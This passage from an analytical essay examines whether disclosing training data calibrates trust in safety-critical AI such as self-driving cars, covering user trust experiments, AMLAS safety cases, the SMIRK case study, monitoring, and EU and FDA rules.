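The quality score also did not measure how well the training data matched a clinic's patients. All 768 patients in the data were women of the Pima, a Native American people, while the study's participants came from a university network in Slovenia. The score was based on problems such as outliers, skewed values and imbalance between the classes. The data could therefore have scored well even for a clinic whose patients were all Slovenian men. A user who took a high score to mean that the data suited local patients would have been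 misled.

Bhattacharya and colleagues interviewed another 30 health workers about the same dashboards. Nineteen thought openness about problems in the data was important for understanding and trust. Thirteen thought such information was crucial for medical researchers but less relevant to people who treat patients.

### When performance contradicts the data

Users often learn about a real system's performance after hearing about its data. In their 2023 experiment, Chen and Sundar showed participants the labelled faces, then randomly assigned each participant to one of three conditions. One group saw no results, another saw the system classify two white and two Black faces correctly, and the third saw it classify both white faces correctly and both Black faces incorrectly.

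The participants then rated three forms of trust from 1 to 7. Cognitive trust is the belief that a system is competent and reliable, affective trust is an emotional bond with it, and behavioural trust is willingness to act on its judgements. The table shows how much correct labels raised each form of trust by making the data seem more credible. The figures are for participants who had watched a crowd worker label faces. Those who had labelled faces themselves, or had only seen that this was possible, showed the same pattern.

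| Form of trust | No results shown | Unbiased results | Biased results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cognitive | +1.35 | +0.66 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Affective | +1.60 | +1.29 | +1.08 |
| Behavioural | +2.32 | +1.78 | +1.39 |

Chen and Sundar conclude that credible data increases trust except when the system shows bias, but their figures support this only for cognitive trust. After the system had misclassified every Black face they saw, participants with well-labelled data no longer thought it more competent than those with badly labelled data did, but they were still more willing to act on its judgements. This combination is worrying on the road, where reliance puts people in danger. Chen and Sundar warn that it could lead to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine despite obvious errors.

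Chen and Sundar suggest that participants may have treated the mistakes as a one-off, since they saw only four faces. That would be a generous reading, because a system that was right about 90% of Black faces would get two in a row wrong only once in 100 tries. However, average behavioural trust across the whole experiment was just 3.06 out of 7, so good data probably made many participants less reluctant to use the system without making them eager. Chen and Sundar randomised only the labels, so the link between credibility and trust is only a correlation.

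### Data or performance

Telling people directly how well systems perform helps them distinguish better systems from worse ones. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), 196 people compared two systems after seeing their performance as percentages. They trusted the better system about 0.7 standard deviations more. This is unsurprising, but premise 5 requires this kind of difference in trust, and the experiments on training data provide much less evidence of it.

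A model's overall accuracy doesn't tell users which of its answers to trust. Zhang and colleagues asked 72 people to predict from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and then let them switch to an AI's answer. Some participants also learned how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people. Participants who didn't see this figure switched about equally often whether the AI's confidence was high or low. Those who saw it switched much more often when the AI's confidence was above 80%. In a second experiment, nine people instead saw how much each attribute had contributed to the AI's answer, which didn't help them judge which answers to trust.

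Better calibration did not make the final answers more accurate. People were right 65% of the time on their own, compared with 75% for the AI, and they did worse than the AI even when its confidence was low. They learned when to doubt the AI but had no better answer to use instead. Something similar could happen when a car warns its driver about fog, since the driver may not see any better than the camera, though either the driver or the car could slow down.

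Information about how a single case relates to the training data can also help. In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021), people saw a score with each result that reflected how closely the input resembled the model's training data. They trusted results with high scores more, and were less willing to base a medical decision on results with low scores. Such a score indicates whether the data includes cases like the current one, which a certificate for the whole dataset does not. But it makes trust more accurate only if the model performs better on inputs that resemble its training data.

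*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* describes a test of a warning about a model's limitations. In the test, 418 people in the UK judged 15 predictions by an AI that looks for melanoma in pictures of skin. Every prediction came with a melanoma score, a familiarity score of the kind just described, and a heatmap. Beforehand, one group saw no example predictions. Three other groups saw confident examples, unconfident examples, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and received the warning that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the AI's answer, even if the lesion was the same.

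People who received this warning trusted the AI more, with average trust of about 73 out of 100, compared with 67 in the group without examples. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no significant difference. The warning may have made the developers seem honest, or the longer introduction may have made the AI seem easier to understand, but the experiment didn't test these explanations.

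Calibration in this study meant the distance between trust and the AI's performance. The group with the warning and the group without examples differed significantly on only three of the six performance measures the researchers used. Everyone judged the same AI, so an overall increase in trust could bring people's trust closer to its performance without making them better at recognising a bad model. The researchers also found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases.

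The researchers conclude that experience with the AI mattered more than the introduction. Participants saw one of five sets of cases, on which the AI did better or worse. Which set they saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their case-by-case trust was, and the introduction explained about 3%. But the way the researchers measured calibration probably inflates the first figure. If everyone reported a trust of 70 regardless of what they saw, those whose AI was right 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, and those whose AI was right 50% of the time would be 20 points off. The sets of cases would then explain all the variation even though nobody had learned anything from them. For the level of trust itself, the sets explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction 5.4%, which is much weaker evidence for the importance of experience.

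None of these experiments compared the effects of giving people information about data and information about performance separately, for models of known and different quality. Still, performance information probably calibrates trust better. It concerns the model itself, people understand it easily, and in Chen and Sundar's experiment it removed the effect of correct labels on cognitive trust. Correct labels raised all three forms of trust most when participants had not seen how the model performed.

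The certificate calculation gives the same answer. Suppose reliable models are ten times as likely as unreliable ones to pass a certain test. A pass should raise the passenger's belief that the model is reliable from 60% to about 94%. If the certificate is independent of the test, it should raise that belief only to about 96%. But this assumes a good test. A score from photographs taken only in sunshine could mislead passengers more than any description of the data, because they would find the score more convincing. Information about the data could help by showing them that the test photographs lacked fog.

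### Questionnaires, low stakes and lay participants

Most of these studies measured trust with questionnaires, which may not predict what people do. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, ratings of trust, trustworthiness and estimated accuracy correlated so strongly (0.87 to 0.93) that participants may not have distinguished between them. Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by recording choices. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 68 nurses and physicians both to rate their trust in an AI's recommendations and to accept or reject them. Researchers could adapt this design to test the effect of information about training data.

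The stakes were also low. Participants in the income experiment gained five cents for a right answer and lost two for a wrong one, and Anik and Bunt's scenarios were imaginary. People might read more carefully when their safety depends on the system, as 11 of Anik and Bunt's 27 participants said they would for more important systems. But passengers would have to do this before a journey, since they can't study a chart while an ambulance is approaching.

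Most participants were lay people, so the results may not apply to doctors or pilots. This limitation matters less for robotaxis, whose passengers are mostly lay people too. Professional training doesn't guarantee well-calibrated trust. According to *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier research, clinicians often could not reliably tell an AI's correct recommendations from its incorrect ones, and their decisions became substantially worse when the AI was wrong. More experienced clinicians tended to trust AI less, which is reasonable because they usually have less to gain from its help.

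Recognising emotions is also different from driving. Some participants may have been reluctant to call a system racially biased, but that would not stop them from pointing out that a car's training data lacked fog. But everyone is familiar with faces, while few passengers know which road conditions are difficult for a camera. People may also be better at spotting faults that affect them, as Black participants were in the experiments on racial bias. A wheelchair user might be quicker than other passengers to ask whether a car's training photographs included wheelchairs.

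## What data evidence adds to a safety case

Perhaps passengers can rely on specialists to judge a car's training data, as they do for aircraft engines. Few people who board an aircraft know how engineers tested its engines, yet their trust can be justified because specialists examined the engines and would have grounded the aircraft if the engines had not passed.

This changes what premise 4 requires. Accurate information about coverage must still reach someone who can check it, but that person can be an inspector instead of a passenger. Passengers' trust must still fall if the model gets worse, so the inspector must be able to recognise a bad model and keep it off the road, and passengers need some reason to think this happens. A developer that inspects itself and publishes only the verdict gives them very little reason to think so.

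An inspector can work from a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its author starts with a top claim, such as "this detector is safe enough for this car", and divides it into smaller claims until each one is supported by evidence such as a test report. Developers already write safety cases for railways, aircraft and nuclear power stations.

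*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for writing safety cases for machine-learning models. Its six stages are setting the scope, writing safety requirements, preparing data, training the model, testing it and installing it in the larger system. Hawkins and colleagues state that data alone cannot guarantee that a model will meet its safety requirements. At the data stage, developers only have to show that the data make it possible to build a model that does.

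### A stop-sign detector, from hazard to evidence

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies AMLAS to an imaginary detector that finds stop signs in a car's camera images. If the detector misses a sign, the car may drive into a junction at speed. The car may also stop suddenly for a sign that isn't there, and the driver behind may hit it.

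They derive three requirements from these hazards. The detector must find the stop sign in 95% of frames with one within 80 metres on the car's path. False detections must occur in fewer than 1% of frames, and the detector must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The top claim is that the detector meets these requirements wherever the car will drive.

| Step | Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
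| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hazards | Missed and false signs are the dangers that the detector must control | A hazard analysis of the whole car | A danger that nobody identified |
| Model requirements | A mean average precision of at least 0.90 in all listed conditions is safe enough | Expert review, or simulation of a car whose detector just meets the target | A detector that meets the target but misses too many signs |
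| Data requirements | Examples of every viable combination of conditions are enough to build such a detector | Expert review and statistical analysis | An important condition missing from the list |
| Data | The datasets contain these combinations, with correct labels | A record of the conditions in each image, and spot checks of labels | Synthetic rain that does not look like real rain |
| Test results | The model meets its requirements on new photographs | Tests on images that the developers never saw | Test images that are easier than real roads |
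| Use | The model still meets its requirements in the car | Tests on the car's own hardware, and monitoring | Failures that the monitoring misses |

A detector could meet the model requirement in the second row and still violate the first safety requirement. If it found stop signs in 90% of frames and never reported a false one, its average precision would be about 0.90, which is enough to pass. But it would miss signs in 10% of frames, twice as many as the safety requirement allows. Paterson and colleagues tell developers to justify the model target by showing that it satisfies all three safety requirements, and an inspector who asked for that justification would discover the mismatch.

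If the figure of 95% of frames is an average over all signs, it also doesn't show whether the detector misses some signs every time. A detector with that average might miss every sign in one frame in 20, which hardly matters if the car gets dozens of frames of each sign. Another might detect 19 of 20 signs in every frame where they appear and never detect the twentieth.

To have a complete dataset, the imaginary developers need images of each viable combination of six features: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden and how badly it is damaged. With three or four levels each, these features make 1,728 combinations, some of which are impossible. The developers find too few images with heavy rain and add synthetic ones. Snow is not one of the six features, so a dataset with no images of snow could still count as complete.

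They also want an equal number of examples of each type of road sign, but they have too few examples of the signs that warn of particular animals. They merge those signs into one class, so the detector can't tell the warnings apart.

Hawkins and colleagues count 16,856 combinations for a system that recognises 43 road signs in seven kinds of weather, at seven times of day and with eight levels of obstruction. They accept that completeness is impossible for most practical systems, and ask developers to identify the gaps and explain why they do not endanger anyone. This is more useful than demanding completeness, because an inspector can question each explanation. Leaving a whole kind of sign out of the training data matters a great deal, but leaving out a 40 mph sign half hidden in light rain early in the morning may not matter much if the model handles similar images well.

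The fog test uses DeepCert, a program that adds increasing amounts of artificial fog to photographs. In the example, the detector's score drops below 0.90 once the fog passes 0.5 on the program's scale. If the car will drive only in thinner fog, the requirement holds. But someone has to establish how 0.5 on the scale compares with real fog, and the program's guarantee covers only altered versions of the photographs in the test set.

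### Checking a published safety case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to a working model and published the whole safety case along with the software and data. SMIRK is an automatic emergency brake for pedestrians that runs only in a driving simulator. It is deliberately limited to a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, the safety case contained all 34 of the documents, datasets and results that AMLAS prescribes.

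The team identified two hazards. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the person may die, though the driver can still brake. If SMIRK brakes for nothing, which engineers call ghost braking, the driver can do almost nothing about it, and this can also be fatal. To control the first hazard, the team required that in 99% of sequences of five images, SMIRK miss a pedestrian in no more than one image. This rules out a model that often fails to detect the same person for half a second, a fault that an average over frames might hide.

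Seven of the data requirements concern completeness and specify ranges for things like walking pace, viewing angle and distance. To meet them, the team generated 4,928 scenarios, 616 for each of eight human figures.

Borg and colleagues published enough for outsiders to check whether the data meet the requirements, and in places the data fall short. One requirement covers every pace from standing still to running at 15 km/h, but every pedestrian in the listed scenarios moves at 1 to 4 metres per second, so none stands still. Yet the system description mentions stationary pedestrians as a case that is difficult for some detection systems.

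The data must also include every type of pedestrian in the domain. The eight figures cover them all, but the developers used only three, all adults, to build the model. The child appears only in the final test set. The team kept the test figures out of development because the simulator offers so little variety, and testing a model on figures it has never seen is fairer. But if the model recognises the child, the test result is the reason to trust it with children, because it was trained only on adults.

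The tests of the whole braking system also have a gap. Borg and colleagues chose 25 scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations. These can't cover every pair of values, despite the paper's claim that they do, because six types of pedestrian and five walking directions alone make 30 pairs, and each scenario covers only one of them. The published table includes 21 of the 30, and only one type of pedestrian, a woman in business clothes, walks straight towards the car.

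These gaps endanger nobody, since SMIRK runs only in simulation. But the safety case still contained a claim inconsistent with its own table, even though automotive specialists from several organisations had formally inspected the requirements and engineers who had not built the model had led the tests. Premise 4 therefore depends on inspectors having access to the underlying evidence. An inspector can find such an error in an afternoon with the list of scenarios, but has to trust the claim if shown only the phrase "full pairwise coverage".

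### Doubts that complete data cannot remove

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, by Burton and Herd, examines the sources of doubt in such an argument. The assumptions behind a claim may be wrong, the evidence may be poor, or good evidence may not support the claim. The table lists the paper's five main supporting claims and adds what complete data can contribute to each.

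| Claim | What complete data can settle | What remains in doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The safety requirements cover everything that matters | Nothing, because the requirements determine which data count as complete | Hazards and kinds of input that nobody listed |
| The data are good enough | Whether every listed kind has enough examples | Wrong labels and unsuitable sources |
| The model's design suits the task | Whether the model had the examples it needed | Shortcuts, badly chosen settings and changes when the model moves to the car's hardware |
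| The model performs well enough | Whether testers tried every listed kind | How often the model fails in real use |
| The system stays safe after release | Nothing | New kinds of input, software updates and unnoticed failures |

Burton and Herd also rank doubts by how easily they can be measured. Chance variation in a test score is the easiest, because statisticians can calculate an interval around the score. Doubt about whether the tests were the right ones is harder to express in numbers. Doubt about whether engineers understand the domain is the hardest, and they have little but judgement to assess it with. A claim of completeness is subject to this last kind of doubt because it depends on someone's list of what the data must cover.

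Burton and Herd use the example of a pedestrian detector. Engineers can't fully define what a pedestrian looks like, so they can't prove that a dataset covers all pedestrians. One remedy is to require the car to detect every obstacle, so that the definition no longer matters. This could protect a wheelchair user missing from the training data. It could also make the car brake for a plastic bag, and such ghost braking is one of the two hazards in SMIRK's safety case. The other remedies are to restrict where the car drives and to keep collecting observations after release. Burton and Herd think a convincing argument for a complex system will depend on such restrictions, at least until experience has reduced the doubt.

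### Unfamiliar inputs and safe fallback

Engineers can also prepare the car for inputs that its training data lacked. When a monitor flags an unfamiliar input, the car can drive more cautiously. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car should slow down and move closer, which may give its camera a good enough view.

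SMIRK's monitor is an autoencoder, the kind of network that Cody and colleagues used to map handwritten digits. It reconstructs images quite accurately when they resemble its training data, so a large reconstruction error suggests that an image differs from that data.

A system's fallback for unfamiliar objects matters as much as its ability to detect them. When SMIRK's monitor rejects an object as unfamiliar, SMIRK does not brake for it and ignores it in every later frame. This works well for a traffic cone. But if the object is a kind of pedestrian missing from the training data, the monitor makes that gap more dangerous, because the detector may have recognised the person correctly before the monitor rejected the detection. This is tolerable in a system that only assists a driver, because the driver can still brake, but a robotaxi would need a different fallback. Borg and colleagues also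 switch the monitor off for objects within 10 metres, because its results on close-up images are highly unreliable.

Monitors share some of the data's weaknesses. The National Academies explain that a network learns to represent only the features that its training required. If a new kind of vehicle differs from known ones in a feature that never varied in the training data, the monitor may not detect the difference. A monitor that checks whether the car is still within its operational domain can also fail, for instance if it relies on a camera to detect fog. Burton and Herd add that engineers can't identify unfamiliar inputs without first defining the familiar ones, which requires the same description of the domain that was in doubt to begin with.

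A calculation with invented figures shows how much a monitor might help. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the detector fails on half of these, or once in 2,000 encounters. If the monitor catches 90% of unfamiliar inputs and the fallback always works, this falls to once in 20,000. But if the monitor also flags 1% of familiar inputs by mistake, there will be about 11 false alarms for every correct one. These would annoy passengers if the car slowed down slightly each time, but endanger them if it stopped on a motorway.

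### Monitoring after release

Paterson and colleagues distinguish two ways to monitor a system in use. In online monitoring, software compares the model's performance with its safety requirements while the system runs. In offline monitoring, people look for changes that make the requirements out of date. For example, clinical use of an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer revealed a hazard that its designers had not foreseen. The system could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. People checking the data for missing kinds of patient would not have been looking for this hazard.

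Monitoring can also fill gaps in the data. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes what carmakers call a data flywheel. Software picks out situations that the model handled badly, annotators relabel them, and developers retrain the model and release the new version. Tesla's flywheel has taken in data from more than nine billion miles of supervised driving.

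This is probably the most practical way to find kinds of input that nobody listed, though it collects only the mistakes that someone or something detects. Each round also changes the model, and Burton and Herd want developers to show that an update which improves one property does not unacceptably worsen another. Waymo's August 2025 release, after which its cars began to pass stopped school buses, would not have met that requirement.

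### What rules and standards require

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the training, validation and test data for a high-risk system to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" in view of the system's purpose. Developers must also record where the data came from, identify gaps that would prevent compliance, and take account of the place and setting in which people will use the system.

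The phrase "to the best extent possible" means that the standard for the data depends on what the developer could have achieved. A developer that searched hard for examples of overturned ambulances and found none might comply, even though a passenger would be no safer than if nobody had searched. Separate articles on risk management and accuracy partly make up for this.

Article 10 also does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own EU safety laws. Officials only have to take it into account when they write new AI rules under those laws. For the systems Article 10 covers, the Act as adopted in 2024 set start dates of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.

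ISO/PAS 8800 is a voluntary specification on AI safety in road vehicles from the International Organization for Standardization. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm follow its guidelines by deriving dataset requirements from the safety requirements, then measuring whether the data meet them. An inspector who asks why 500 examples of overturned ambulances are enough can then expect an answer based on risk rather than on how hard the examples were to find. But the researchers describe existing standards as high-level guidance, so developers still have to choose the numbers and defend them.

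The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also does not set the level. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI in medical devices recommends that manufacturers describe how they collected their data, how well the data represent the intended patients, and how they kept test data separate from training data. The agency considers this information alongside the device's test results. Under separate guidance, it can authorise in advance a plan for future changes, including retraining on new data. This suits models that improve through monitoring.

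A justified level of completeness is the better standard where an error can kill, because it ties the amount of data to the harm that a gap could cause. It also requires more capable inspectors, since they have to judge whether the justification is sound. SMIRK's reviewers missed an error that they could have found by multiplication alone.

### Documentation and the source of the data

Inspectors can't check a dataset without records of how it was made. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, first released in 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with answers to standard questions. The questions cover why its makers created it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, which uses suit it and who maintains it. The summaries that Anik and Bunt tested on ordinary users present this kind of information in simpler form.

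Audits suggest that the public sees little data evidence. In 2024, Fehr and colleagues scored the public documentation of 14 AI products for radiology that were approved for sale in Europe. The median transparency score was 29%, and information about training data was among the main gaps. Regulators and certifiers may have seen more, but an outside specialist could not have checked a claim of completeness for most of these products. The Data Provenance Initiative, which traced the origins of more than 1,800 text datasets, found that popular hosting sites gave no licence for over 70% of them. Sites that don't record a dataset's licence may also lack good records of who labelled it.

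A dataset can also be complete, consistent and neatly labelled but come from a source that nobody should rely on. Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Trustworthiness of AI Training Dataset using Subjective Logic*, treat quality and trustworthiness as separate properties for this reason. Subjective logic is a way of calculating with incomplete evidence. If r observations support a claim and s count against it, then

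belief = r ÷ (W + r + s) and uncertainty = W ÷ (W + r + s),

where W is a fixed weight for what the inspector doesn't know at the start. With W set to 2, eight spot checks that all find correct labels give a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. With 98 such checks, belief rises to 0.98.

But the supplier of the data might have done all the checking. In that case, subjective logic can discount the supplier's report by how much the inspector trusts the supplier. The simplest version multiplies the reported belief by that trust, so if the inspector trusts the supplier at 0.6, a reported belief of 0.98 shrinks to about 0.59. Most of the remainder becomes uncertainty, because a favorable report from a supplier the inspector doubts is not evidence that the labels are wrong.

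In their experiment on traffic-sign images, Ouattara and colleagues studied class imbalance, which anyone with the dataset can measure by counting the images in each class. A supplier's reliability is much harder to measure, and the 0.6 in this example is a guess. An inspector would often learn more by independently relabelling a random sample of images.

### Models with undisclosed training data

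For some systems, nobody outside one company can check whether the training data is complete. Developers often build on a general-purpose model that another company trained on undisclosed data. This now happens in driving. Abbaspour and colleagues describe systems that use models trained on both images and language to perceive the road and plan the car's path. The car's developer can count the ambulances in the photographs it adds during further training, but not those in the much larger collection used to train the original model.

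Disclosure may be getting worse. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an audit of leading AI companies by academic researchers, gave them an average of 58 points out of 100 in 2024 and 40 in 2025, though the scores are not strictly comparable because some of the questions changed. Training data was among the subjects the companies were most secretive about. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Such a summary can show the main sources of the data, but is unlikely to show how many examples of ambulances in fog the data contains.

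Secrecy also weakens test results. AMLAS requires final test data that had no influence on the model. If the training data are secret, nobody can confirm this for photographs from the internet, because the model may have learned from the same ones. Developers can avoid this problem by taking new photographs.

According to the National Academies, existing methods of mathematical verification cannot scale up to give meaningful safety guarantees for these models, and new approaches are needed in the spirit of "trust but verify". A developer can still write a safety case for such a system, but most of the evidence has to come from fresh tests, a narrow domain, independent backup systems and monitoring. The developer has to leave out the claim that the training data are complete, because nobody could defend it to an inspector.

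### An informed public

The National Academies committee sees building public trust as keeping people informed of the risks and benefits of safety-critical systems that use machine learning. It does not advocate broad public trust in these systems. It wants manufacturers to demonstrate that a system is sufficiently safe before widespread use, rather than leaving investigators to find out after accidents. It also recommends teaching people about the limits of machine learning so that they do not become overconfident.

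The committee wants the public to know which data sources developers used. It also proposes an independent, publicly funded body that would regularly publish safety analyses, much as other bodies publish crash-test results. Developers would have to report crashes and near misses in which a system misread its surroundings, and the body would add recent failures to its test scenarios.

Incident reports and test results would better justify passengers' trust in self-driving cars than a list of training data sources, because they would look worse if the cars became less safe. The list would mainly help researchers, journalists and rival engineers, who might notice that all the photographs came from sunny cities. They could then tell passengers, who would not need to read the list themselves.
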